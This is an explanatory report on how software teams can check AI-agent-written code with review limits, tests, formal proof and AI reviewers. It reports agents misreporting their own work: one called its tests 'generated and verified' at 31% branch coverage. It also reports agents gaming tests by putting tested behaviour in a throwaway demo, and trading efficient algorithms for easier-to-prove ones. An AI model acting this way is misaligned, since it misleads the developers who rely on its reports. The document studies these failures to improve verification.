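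*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) lists 1,596 flaws reported and 97 patched as of 22 May. Over the next 23 weeks or so, Anthropic reported an average of roughly 150 flaws a week while maintainers patched about 23, so the number of reported but unpatched flaws rose from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. These rates are approximate. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company lowered some totals in November after finding that many reports duplicated others. Some of the unpatched flaws were reported recently, and maintainers will decide that others aren't worth fixing.

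Paying outside firms to check findings first shifts part of the burden of checking back to the finder, which is fairer to maintainers. It also limits how many reports reach them, since the firms had reviewed only about a sixth of the possible flaws. But confirming that a bug is real doesn't establish whether a maintainer should spend time on it. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Garrity, who works for a company that sells vulnerability data, compared Claude's severity ratings with those of maintainers. Of the flaws both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Sorting reports by Claude's ratings would therefore give a maintainer little help, because nearly all of them would be at the top.

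Companies that scan their own code seem to fix flaws faster than open-source projects do. Customers of an Anthropic security tool used a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to these companies fixing their own software, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. Each company also employed the people who dealt with the results, so it could match the amount of scanning to what they could handle.

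### What a limit turns away

Any limit will sometimes reject good work. This matters more for a vulnerability report than for a new feature, because the flaw is still there and an attacker may find it. curl's July closure seems to have done no harm, but Stenberg said in August that it was too early to know. A project that closes its channel for security reports should at least keep a way to report emergencies.

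Waiting also wastes some of the checking, though this is a smaller problem. Garrity found 18 flaws that projects had patched before Anthropic reported them.

Restrictions also make it harder for newcomers to get started. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a study of popular GitHub projects in which casual contributors were 49% of all contributors but wrote under 2% of the commits. A project that shuts them out loses very little code this year, but it may lose future maintainers, since owners have traditionally chosen them by watching what newcomers do. Another study it cites, of 294 repositories, estimated that the merge rate for one-time contributors had already fallen 18% below where it would otherwise have been.

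In the survey, 55.6% of reviewers said that if a newcomer's request looked like careless AI work, they would first have the author show that they understood it. Only 12.6% would close it for appearing to be unedited AI output. Asking authors to show their understanding is a good compromise while such requests are rare. When they are common, a project could reserve a fixed number of review hours each week for people it doesn't know, so that newcomers compete with each other for those hours and don't take up the time needed for other work.

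A company's main objection to a limit is that it has paid for output it won't use. Forty unused changes a week would cost $760 in agent bills at $19 per pull request, the rate at the company that told its developers to double their output. Reviewing them at a load of 0.8 would take another 50 hours of capacity, or $5,000 at the invented price of $100 an hour used earlier. The value of the sound changes among them is a larger loss than the agent's bill. A company can avoid that bill by applying the limit before the work starts, when a developer decides which tasks to give to agents.

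### A cap for the example team

To keep the review load at 0.8, the example team can admit

0.8 × 50 hours ÷ 1 hour per change = 40 changes a week

The cap matches what the team handles now, and about 1.6 faults a week would still escape. Because the cap stays fixed as the team's agents get faster, the team forgoes a growing share of the output they could produce.

| Changes the agents could produce each week | Load without a cap | Share forgone with a cap of 40 |
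|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.8 | 0% |
| 50 | 1.0 | 20% |
| 80 | 1.6 | 50% |
| 200 | 4.0 | 80% |
| 400 | 8.0 | 90% |

A team that can submit only one change in ten will keep more than a tenth of the value if its developers can tell which changes are worth most and submit those. The developers would also have time to check their own work before submitting it. If that cut the share of faulty changes from 10% to 5%, only 0.8 faults a week would escape.

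A cap on open requests, the kind GitHub offers, limits how many can be open at once rather than how many are submitted each week. Suppose the team has five developers and each may have two requests open. If their agents open a new request as soon as one closes, ten are always open and the reviewers are always busy, a load of 1. The reviewers finish 50 changes a week, so each change takes 10 ÷ 50 = 0.2 weeks, or one working day. This keeps waits short, but reviewers with no slack will be tempted to hurry. The team could use both caps, allowing each developer eight new requests a week and no more than two open at a time.

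Developers can get around a limit on the number of requests by putting more into each one. A weekly limit of eight hours of review time per developer therefore works better than a limit of eight requests. The team can estimate the time each request will take from its own measurements of how long changes take to read. Urgent repairs should have a separate reserve of review time, so that nobody has to leave a service broken because they have used up their share.

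Once agents are very fast, hiring reviewers does little to reduce the share of possible changes that a team forgoes. Ten more review hours a week would raise the cap from 40 changes a week to 48, so a team that could produce 400 would forgo 88% of them instead of 90%. Halving the time it takes to check each change would raise the cap to 80.

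## Using tests, static analysis and formal proof

Automating part of the checking can reduce the time people spend on each change. Machine time is cheap and a team can buy more of it in minutes, so automated checks can grow with agents' output, unlike reviewers' hours. But a machine can only compare code with something that someone has specified, such as an expected answer or a rule, and the check will be wrong or incomplete if the specification is.

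### One function and five ways to check it

Suppose the online shop takes £10 off an order of three items. If the customer returns one, the shop has to know how much of the discount belonged to it. An agent writes a short function to split a discount, in pence, among the items. The function divides the discount by the number of items, rounds down, and gives each item the result.

The agent's unit test, an automated test of this one function, splits 900 pence among three items, checks that each gets 300, and passes. The test runs every line of the function but doesn't reveal that the function loses a penny when it splits 1,000 pence among three items, because it gives each one 333.

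Mutation testing shows how much the tests would miss. A tool makes small deliberate changes to the code, called mutants, and reruns the tests on each one. A mutant is "killed" if a test fails and survives if they all pass. Replacing the division with multiplication makes the agent's test fail, but rounding up instead of down does not, because 900 divides evenly by three. The surviving mutant shows that no test covers an uneven split. Someone still has to decide what the code should do in that case, since rounding down is wrong and rounding up is also wrong because it gives away two pence too many.

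A property-based test replaces the expected answer with a rule that should hold for every input, and a tool checks the rule on random inputs. For code that splits a discount across the items in an order, the obvious rule is that the shares add up to the discount. With random totals and orders of up to 50 items, about nine in ten orders would violate this rule.

The agent now corrects the function by giving the leftover pennies, one each, to the first items in the order, so that 1,000 becomes 334, 333 and 333. The property test passes. But suppose the new version stores the number of items in a single byte, which can hold only 0 to 255. For an order of 256 items, the stored number wraps round to zero, and the function crashes when it divides by it. The random orders never had more than 50 items, so the property test can't find this crash however long it runs.

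A formal proof covers every input. The developer states the rule in a language such as Dafny or Lean, and a program checks each logical step from the code to the rule. Let n be the number of items, q the rounded-down share and r the number of leftover pennies. Then r items receive q + 1 and the rest receive q, so the shares add up to

r(q + 1) + (n − r)q = nq + r = total

This is true for any order with at least one item. The proof fails for the one-byte version because storing n in a byte is safe only if n is at most 255, and nothing guarantees that. The developer has to use a larger integer type or make the shop refuse orders of more than 255 items.

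Static analysis searches code for patterns that often cause trouble, without running it. An analyser might well have warned about the one-byte counter, or about dividing by zero when an order is empty. It would not have flagged the missing penny, because no general rule about programs requires discount shares to add up to the full discount.

The proof doesn't rule out every faulty function, because one that gave the whole discount to the first item would also satisfy the rule. A customer could then return the other two items for a full refund and keep the entire £10 discount. To prevent this, someone has to add a rule that no two shares may differ by more than a penny. If the shop wanted to divide the discount in proportion to price, the function proved correct would still be the wrong one.

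| Check | What it establishes | What a person must supply | What makes human effort grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit test | The code gives the expected answers on the chosen inputs | Inputs and correct answers | New or changed behaviour |
| Property-based test | No generated input broke the rule | The rule and the range of inputs | New or changed rules |
| Mutation testing | Which small changes to the code the tests would miss | A judgement on each surviving mutant | Survivors, so weakly tested code costs most |
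| Static analysis | The tool found none of the patterns it looks for | A choice of patterns, and decisions on false alarms | Warnings |
| Formal proof | The code meets the specification on every input, given the stated assumptions | The specification and the assumptions | New or changed specifications |

Of the five, static analysis needs the least human work per added line of code. OpenHands, a company that sells coding agents, ran three static analysis tools on one of its own codebases as it grew from 61,000 lines to 148,000. Wang and Smith (2026), in *The Verification Stack*, report that overcomplicated code and possible security weaknesses became less common, an improvement they credit to the company's AI reviewer. A maintainability score got worse, but its formula penalizes longer code regardless of quality.

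### When the same agent writes the code and the tests

An agent can also write the tests, but if it works from the finished code, it may record what the code does instead of what it should do. A test of the first version of the discount function might expect 333, 333 and 333. That test would pass despite the fault, then fail when a developer corrected the function.

Agents write weak tests even when they start from a specification. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) gave agents built on six recent models the specifications of whole applications, then ran the agents' tests on an average of 74 mutants per application, each a version with one requirement broken. The best agent's tests caught 55% of the mutants, and four of the six agents' tests caught fewer than 40%. The agents seem to have understood the requirements, since 88% of their tests passed on a correct implementation and their own implementations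 passed up to 93% of the reference tests. But they wrote too few tests and missed the combinations of inputs that would have exposed a fault. In *TDD-Agent* (2026), an agent writes its tests before the code and then improves both together. This approach beat the alternatives, but many of the remaining failures occurred because the agent's tests missed a hidden defect.

A project's existing tests often don't run any of the code that an AI agent changes. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that existing tests ran 61.5% of the lines that agents changed in Java projects and 27.0% in Python projects. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, the tests ran none of the changed lines. When such a pull request passes the tests, the team learns only that the change hasn't broken anything the tests already covered.

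An agent's own report can't replace measuring how much of the code its tests cover. *SCATE* (2026) describes an agent, Gemini CLI, that reported its tests as "generated and verified" when they had followed only 31% of the code's branches, which are the alternative paths a program can take at each decision.

Agents can also pass tests without delivering what somebody asked for. In *Building to the Test* (2026), agents had to build a code library, a set of functions for other programs to use. When they could run the tests as they worked, they put the tested behaviour into a throwaway demo and left the library unused or missing. When they couldn't run the tests, they built too little of the library. Keeping some tests hidden from the agent therefore helps detect this behaviour but may not prevent it.

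Human reviewers reject a lot of code that passes automated tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examines a benchmark that uses such tests to score agents on real programming problems. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes. They would have rejected about half of those that passed. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and METR points out that they could not respond to feedback, as a human developer would. Better agents would lower the rejection rate, but the tests would still cover only part of what maintainers care about.

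*Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) examined agents' bug fixes that people closed without merging. Failed tests explained 18.1% of the closures, and in a further 15.3% the fix was wrong or incomplete. Human judgement of correctness therefore stopped almost as many of these fixes as the tests did.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers often write tests to confirm one particular change, so the tests can also reject a different solution that is just as good.

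In *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), one experienced developer gives the rule that a new test should fail when someone undoes the change it is meant to cover. Checking this takes little effort, and a machine can do it for every request. The check catches tests that would pass whatever the code did, but it misses the test that expects 333 three times, because that test does fail when the function is missing.

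A better protection is to take the expected answers from somewhere other than the code. Before the agent starts, the person making the request can write down three or four examples, including an awkward one such as £10 split among three items. This takes a few minutes and often shows that the request was unclear. For the expired discount codes, an example with a customer in California would have forced someone to decide which time zone's midnight counted, though only if someone had thought to include it.

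### The load on machines and people

More changes mean more test runs. CircleCI's average throughput rose 59% in a year, but the median team's activity on developers' separate branches rose only 15%, so the growth must have been concentrated in some teams. Hyrax's *CI throughput up 59%, main-branch success at 70.8%* (2026), a software vendor's summary of those figures, adds that 70.8% of runs on the main version succeeded, against CircleCI's benchmark of 90%. That means nearly three in ten runs failed, compared with one in ten at the benchmark, and each failure means work for a person or an agent.

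Buying more servers doesn't remove every limit on testing. Two changes can each pass alone but fail together, so a careful team tests each change against the latest main version just before merging it. If the team tests one change at a time and each test run takes half an hour, it can merge at most 48 changes a day. The earlier tenfold example has 400 changes a week, or about 57 a day. The team could instead test ten changes as a batch and look for the cause only if the batch fails. This works well if each change has a 2% chance of failing, because 82% of batches will pass, but at a 10% chance only 35% will.

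Some tests also fail at random, perhaps because a server responded slowly. Suppose each of the 400 changes goes through three test runs, 2% of the runs fail this way, and someone spends 15 minutes on each false alarm. That would take 6 of the example team's 50 hours every week.

Supplying the expected answers takes more time. If a person spends ten minutes on each change, 400 changes need 67 hours, which is more than the team has. Many changes, such as tidying code or making it faster, shouldn't alter what the software does, so the existing tests can check them. If half the changes are like this, the others need about 33 hours. Reading code for 33 hours would catch about 2 of the week's 40 faulty changes, so supplying expected answers is a better use of the time if it lets the tests catch more than 2. Even weak tests should manage that. But the work would leave the team little time to learn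 how its own software works.

### Seventeen million lines of proof

The most extreme case of machine checking so far comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Anthropic's model Claude and published it as about 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines.

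At 400 lines an hour, a person would need

17,000,000 ÷ 400 = 42,500 hours

to read the original, or about 21 working years of 2,000 hours each. The short version would take 190 hours, nearly five weeks. Both estimates are generous, because 400 lines an hour is a pace for ordinary code. The fastest checking program took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on the full proof, running on 64 processor threads, according to Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

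People still had to confirm that the theorem stated in Lean was the Riemann hypothesis, that the definitions behind it were right, that the proof added no assumptions, and that the checking program worked.

The Lean statement of the Riemann hypothesis is one line long and says that wherever the zeta function equals zero, the real part of the input is ½, leaving aside the negative even numbers and the point 1. Other people had written it beforehand, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes adding it to Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Alpöge and Claude therefore couldn't make the problem easier by rewording it, and two separate tools confirmed that they had proved exactly Mathlib's version.

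Formal statements are easy to get subtly wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right and compiles. It is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove that version, so someone would notice the mistake. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous, because its proof will pass Lean's check. In October 2026, OpenAI released 290 papers with Lean code attached. In about 38, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said it did.

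A one-line statement also depends on how its words are defined. Experts had vetted Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, and Sutherland checked that the Mathlib files used in the proof matched the official ones byte for byte. Definitions in newer subjects may not have had this scrutiny. An AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and the Xena post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked them carefully. Checking them at 400 lines an hour would take 14 hours, which is manageable but requires someone who knows the subject well.

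An axiom is an assumption that Lean accepts without proof, so an agent that added a convenient one could prove anything. Lean can list the axioms that a theorem uses, and this proof uses only the three standard ones. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, found the same in separate checks of the long and short versions.

The program that checks proofs can have bugs too. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, another famous problem, and Lean accepted it. The proof was invalid and exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, the small program that makes the final check on every proof. A separately written checker, nanoda, also accepted it. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains that the false proof relied on a different bug in each program, and that nanoda's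 developers had already fixed theirs. An up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the proof, although Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, remarks that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that the main one had missed. De Moura reports that his team fixed Lean's kernel within an hour of the bug report.

*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes four extra checkers that now come with Lean. One of them, con-leche, has a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. That proof assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent, and a bug in the compiler that builds con-leche could still cause an error. To guard against compiler bugs, the team wrote a second version in another programming language. Both versions and several other checkers accepted the Riemann proof.

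Mathematicians therefore know that the hypothesis is true, but they don't yet understand the proof. Alpöge calls the argument "incredibly long at the moment" and intends to write it up properly. Rubinstein's draft guide is 265 pages long and still relies on the Lean code for thirteen steps. A software team could safely run a proved program that nobody understood, but would struggle to decide how to change it.

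### Why most software has no such statement

Software requirements are often less exact and less stable than a mathematical conjecture such as the Riemann hypothesis, which has meant the same thing since 1859. The rule "reject expired codes" has no exact meaning until someone chooses a time zone, and if the shop later changes the rule, someone has to revise the specification and an agent has to repair the proof. Much of what people want from software, such as a checkout page that customers find easy to use, can't be written as a theorem at all. The shop also depends on a payment company's servers, and a proof can only assume that they behave as documented.

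Some kinds of software have precise specifications, including encryption, file formats and rules about who may see what. Amazon's cloud business uses Lean for Cedar, a language in which companies write such access rules. According to Lean's website, the engineers build a model of Cedar, prove security properties of the model, and then check that the model and the production code give the same outputs for the same inputs. This last step, called differential testing, is useful even without a proof. For example, if an agent rewrites a function to make it faster, the old version can supply the right answer for any input.

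Agents can draft specifications, but proving that code meets a poor specification is of little use. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reproduced an existing method in which a model writes Dafny code and Dafny's verifier checks it. On a set of short programming exercises, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but only 1.9% of those had a rule about their results that was tied to a separate specification. Another 94.7% had no rule about their results, so Dafny had proved little more than that they would finish running without an invalid operation. The method's instructions never asked for such a rule, so the finding is better evidence of how people report "verified" code than of what the model could do.

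Having a specification isn't enough either, because it can be too weak. One of their examples is a function that should return the largest number in a list. Its specification requires only that the result be zero or more, so a function that always returns zero passes. Vempaty and colleagues built a system that requires a link to the specification, which it checks in under 10 milliseconds. Even so, 11.5% of its verified programs on one set of exercises, and 14.8% on another, failed tests that the system hadn't been given.

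### Whether proof will become routine

Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) made the most realistic measurement so far in *Vero*. They adapted 43 whole projects from real codebases, reviewed all 2,705 specifications by hand, and gave agents 90 minutes per project to write both the code and the proofs. The best agent, using GPT-5.5, proved 87.3% of the specifications and completed 27 of the 43 projects. The next best completed 8, and there were 10 that no agent completed. Newer models would probably do better, especially with more time, since the weaker agents were still writing when time ran out.

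The best agent typically wrote 65 lines of code and 1,077 lines of proof per project. The length of the proofs matters much less because nobody needs to read them. People still had to review the specifications, and even careful reviewers missed several errors. Ye and colleagues found these by letting agents submit a proof that a specification was impossible to satisfy. The specifications also didn't mention speed, and in five cases an agent replaced an efficient algorithm with a simpler, slower one that was easier to prove correct.

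The argument that formal proof will become routine rests on how quickly the effort it takes has fallen. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that people spent about 20 work-years on the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which has around 500,000 lines. In 2026, Anthropic's AI produced 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, gives instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model verify their own papers. The con-leche checker shows that AI can also write practical software and prove it correct. Claude did both for con-leche, which checks the whole of Mathlib in about 100 seconds and executes fewer instructions than the official kernel. But Claude worked under heavy supervision from an expert, Joachim Breitner. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann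 con leche*, recounts that he had already spent weeks with Claude on a different design before abandoning it as too slow.

Sceptics doubt that the translation into formal language is reliable. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that OpenAI's Lean proof of a result about fluid flow doesn't correspond to the written proof it accompanied. They also show that, in general, resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is harder than any problem a computer can solve. The mismatch matters less for deciding whether a theorem is true, because any valid proof of the right statement is enough. The general result is about machines working from the text alone, whereas a developer can ask the customer what she meant. The objection does apply when an agent turns a vague request into a specification that nobody checks, then proves that its code meets that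 specification.

Some of Lean's leading experts are optimistic about AI but warn that a rush to formalize everything would more likely do lasting damage than good (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, 2026). A company that had agents write thousands of specifications in a month could have a similar problem, because later proofs would build on definitions that nobody had checked.

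Proof will probably become routine for components whose purpose is stable and easy to state, such as encryption, permissions and arithmetic with money. It will help much less where the hard part is deciding what the software should do. A manager can prepare without hiring a Lean expert by asking now for property-based tests in the first kind of component, because the same rules can be used for tests and proofs. For example, a tool can test the rule that the shares of a discount must add up to the whole discount on 100 random orders, or prove it for all orders.

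## Using AI to review AI output

An AI reviewer is a language model that reads a change and comments on it, approves it or rejects it. Unlike tests and proofs, which can only check what someone has specified, it can also raise a problem that nobody wrote a rule about. If the request was to "reject expired codes", for example, it might point out that nobody specified which time zone determines when a code expires. A team can run it on every change, however many its agents produce. But it may miss a fault on one run and catch it on the next, and it sometimes reports faults that don't exist.

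### How an AI reviewer works

The simplest AI reviewer receives only the diff (the added and removed lines) and writes its comments in one pass. This is quick, but whether a line is wrong often depends on code elsewhere. For example, a discount function that stores the number of items in a single byte is safe if the shop already refuses orders of more than 100 items. A reviewer with access to the whole repository can search for such a limit instead of guessing.

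Anthropic's *Code Review*, the documentation for a product that reviews pull requests on GitHub, describes a more thorough design. When a developer opens a pull request, several agents read the diff and the surrounding code in parallel, each looking for a different kind of problem. A second step checks every suspected problem against how the code behaves and drops the false positives. The system then removes duplicates, ranks the remaining findings by severity and posts each one on the relevant line. It doesn't approve or block the change. A team can add a file of instructions on which folders to skip, how many minor comments to allow, and what evidence to give, such as a specific line for every claim about the code's behaviour.

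Some reviewers also run the software. Wang and Smith describe a second agent at OpenHands that installs the program, starts it, and tries the changed feature as a user would. It then posts a report that lists the commands it ran and anything it couldn't check, with screenshots. At the online shop, such an agent could place an order with an expired code.

The reviewer also has to decide which of its suspicions to mention. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain how OpenAI approached this for the reviewer built into its Codex agent. They wanted comments that maximize

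P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct review comment saves an hour of later repair, every comment takes two minutes to check, and a wrong one wastes another ten. If p is the chance that a comment is correct, it is worth posting when 60p − 2 − 10(1 − p) is above zero, which happens when p exceeds about 17%. A comment that would save only one minute isn't worth posting even if it is certain to be correct. This is why a good reviewer leaves out most remarks about style but mentions a possible security hole.

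### Precision and recall

Two measures describe how well a reviewer does. Precision is the share of its objections that are right. Recall, or the detection rate, is the share of faulty changes it objects to.

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, measured both for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Shen and Zhang work for a company whose product puts every change through an AI reviewer. They collected 90 agent-written fixes for Django, a framework for building websites, all of which had passed a benchmark's tests. Stricter tests and a later check of the labels showed that 55 were wrong. The reviewer received the original issue and the whole repository, and it could write and run its own tests. It had no internet access and could not see the tests used for scoring. These are its verdicts at the high effort setting, which lets the model do more work before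 it answers.

| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes | 30 | 25 | 55 |
| Sound changes | 2 | 33 | 35 |

Precision was 30 ÷ 32 = 94%, and recall was 30 ÷ 55 = 55%.

The precision figure wouldn't apply to most teams, because more than half of these changes were faulty. Suppose the example team produces 400 changes a week, of which 40 are faulty. At the same rates, the reviewer would reject about 22 of the 40 faulty changes and 21 of the 360 sound ones, so its precision would be only 51%. The false alarm rate is also uncertain: with 2 of 35 sound changes wrongly rejected, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%.

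Raising Opus's effort from low to medium increased recall from 33% to 53%, but raising it to high only brought recall to 55%. The average cost of a review rose from 4 cents at low effort to 9 at medium and 12 at high. At low effort, Opus accepted 18 changes without any recorded reasoning. A much smaller model, Haiku 5.5, reached 49% recall at high effort for less than a cent per review, with four false alarms.

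For 32 of the 55 faulty changes, the stricter test may have checked behaviour that the issue didn't require. Some of the reviewer's misses may therefore have been reasonable, and its real recall could be higher than 55%. When Shen and colleagues left those changes out, the sample was too small to show that high effort was better than low.

### What the labs report about their own code

OpenAI's AI code reviewer automatically checks every pull request in the company's internal repositories, and many engineers also run it before submitting code. By October 2025, it was also handling more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day. Trębacz and colleagues accepted that the tool would miss some faults in return for higher precision, because they expected engineers to bypass a slow or noisy tool.

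Another test varied how much the AI reviewer could see. Experienced engineers judged its comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. With only the diff, GPT-5 found many important problems but raised many false alarms. Giving it the repository and letting it run code improved both precision and recall, and training it specifically for review improved the results further.

Authors changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The figure was 53% for requests that people wrote and 46% for those that Codex wrote alone. The reviewer commented on 36% of the Codex requests. These percentages are only a rough guide to precision, because an author may accept a pointless suggestion when the change is easy, or reject a good one. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz recalls deciding that a comment on her code was wrong, then discovering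 after an hour's investigation that it was right.

OpenAI calls over-reliance a serious risk because teams could treat a review with no comments as a guarantee that a change is safe. Trębacz says in the talk that people had already begun to do this. The company reports that fewer merged requests now need a later bug fix, which suggests that the reviewer does more good than harm, but it gives no numbers.

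Anthropic runs a similar system on nearly every internal pull request. The company's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that code output per engineer had tripled in a year and that reviewers were only skimming many pull requests. After Anthropic introduced the AI reviewer, the share of pull requests with substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. The AI reviewer once flagged a one-line change that would have stopped users from logging in to a service, and the engineer said afterwards that they would have missed the problem.

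Engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect in Anthropic's figures. This isn't directly comparable to OpenAI's result, where almost half the comments led to no change, because Anthropic's figure leaves out bad comments that engineers ignored without marking.

Each of these reviews takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25. At $20 each, 400 reviews a week would cost $8,000, the same as 80 hours of human review at a hypothetical rate of $100 an hour. Those 80 hours would catch about 5 of the 40 faulty changes, so the AI reviewer would be the better buy if it caught more than roughly 12% of them. But Shen and colleagues paid 12 cents per review, and a team should find out how many more faults the $20 reviews catch in its own code before paying over a hundred times as much.

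Outside tests are a useful check on companies' claims about their own products. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI reviewers on the pull requests that had introduced 174 known bugs in open-source projects. The best two, built on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third of the bugs. Google's Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1%, although 78% of its comments were useful. A manager who asked only whether developers liked the comments would have thought the tool was working well, even though it missed most of the bugs.

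Newer models would probably find more of the bugs, and most of these reviewers worked from the diff. The bugs were also harder than average in one respect, since they had all passed whatever checks the project made before merging.

### The cost of noise

Someone has to deal with the comments. If an AI reviewer leaves three comments on each of 400 changes and each takes two minutes to assess, the total is

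400 × 3 × 2 = 2,400 minutes, or 40 hours

That is 40 of the example team's 50 review hours, which leaves time to read only ten changes in full.

Responding to the AI reviewer's comments could still be a good use of the time. In 40 hours of reading code, people would catch 2.4 faults. If the reviewer catches a third of the week's 40 faulty changes and people respond correctly to its comments, they would stop about 13 in the same time. At the 55% catch rate that Claude Opus 5.5 achieved, they would stop 22. The other 18 would still reach users, compared with 1.6 when the team wrote 40 changes and read them all.

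The calculation depends on the number of comments. Anthropic's reviewer averages 0.5 findings on requests of under 50 lines and 7.5 on those of over 1,000 lines. At two minutes per finding, checking the findings would take under 7 hours for 400 small requests and 100 hours for 400 large ones. Two minutes is also optimistic for a subtle problem, as Trębacz's hour shows. The time spent assessing comments may be one reason why developers in Newman and colleagues' survey who used AI for review didn't find the volume of requests easier to handle.

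False alarms do further damage if they lead developers to stop reading the comments. If developers dismiss half the comments unread, an AI reviewer that flags 55% of faults will stop only about 27% of them.

A team can reduce its work by letting an agent respond to review comments. Wang and Smith describe a loop in which an agent fixes whatever the reviewer flagged and resubmits the change until every check passes, and only then involves a person. But an unnecessary comment can lead the agent to make an unnecessary edit. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that language models can judge correct code as failing its requirements, and that more elaborate instructions can make this worse. The agent should therefore be allowed to reject a comment and explain why.

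### The case for replacing human reviewers

If AI reviewers catch about as many faults as people do, a team might ask whether people still need to review. *The End of Code Review*, by the software researcher Martin Monperrus, argues that most code changes no longer need a human reader.

Monperrus argues that AI agents can serve each purpose of code review. To find defects, an agent can consult the full file, the tests and the history of every function, while a person usually reads only the diff. Agents can also enforce naming and documentation conventions. They can spread knowledge by writing an explanation of each change when it merges, which he considers more reliable than a busy colleague's remarks. They can suggest and test fixes at any hour.

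He then argues that having agents write code and people review it is a dead end. When people see hundreds of plausible lines and passing tests, they approve what looks right, so the review gives a false sense of security. Review also becomes the bottleneck. Developers at large companies spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on it, and that time becomes less useful as agents catch more of the faults.

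He would have an independent agent review each change and keep human approval for risky changes, new architectural decisions and regulated code. When critics say that agents can't judge whether a change fits the long-term design, he replies that human reviewers rarely judge that either, and that such judgments belong in separate design reviews.

Much of this is a persuasive criticism of overloaded human review. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites research at Mozilla in which 54% of reviews missed bugs in the commits they approved. The case for agents is weaker. The paper reports no new experiment, and it relies partly on evidence that AI comments resemble human ones, which is a poor guide to how many faults AI reviewers miss. An agent's explanation also spreads no knowledge unless somebody reads it, whereas a human reviewer has to learn something about the change to review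 it properly.

### Shared blind spots

A second check is most useful when it catches what the first one missed. Suppose the example team keeps reading all 40 of its weekly changes and adds an AI reviewer with 55% recall. The human reviewers miss 1.6 of the 4 faults. If the AI reviewer is as likely to catch those as any others, about 0.7 faults escape (1.6 × 0.45). If it catches only faults that the human reviewers also catch, all 1.6 still escape.

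If a model makes a mistake in code because of a gap in its training, a reviewing model with the same gap will probably accept the mistake. OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write and review code. Its reviewer found a larger share of known problems in human-written code than in Codex's. Shared blind spots would produce this difference, but the problems left in Codex's code may simply have been harder to find.

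Experiments on writing code show that models tend to make the same mistakes. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 study with agents in place of student programmers. They had agents write the same missile-warning program many times, using different models and programming languages, and ran 48 of the programs on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

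Many of the shared failures came from the same geometry error. The program had to find the smallest circle that encloses three points, but agents from several companies instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. When the researchers took a majority vote among groups of three programs, average failures fell from 387 to 131 per million. Most of that improvement came from outvoting a single program that failed on 10,469 inputs.

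Monperrus thus co-wrote some of the best evidence for an objection to his own argument. His answer in *The End of Code Review* is to run several independent reviewers, possibly based on different models, and require them to agree. This would help, but the shared geometry mistake shows that models from different companies can agree and still be wrong. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports similar evidence from twelve models and 224 problems. Programs from different models failed in more varied ways than programs from one model, but still failed on the same tests far more often than chance would predict.

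### Whether a different model helps

Two experiments directly tested whether using a second model improves review. In one, *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two reviews by Claude, in sessions with no memory of writing the work, found 43% of the errors. One review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 57%.

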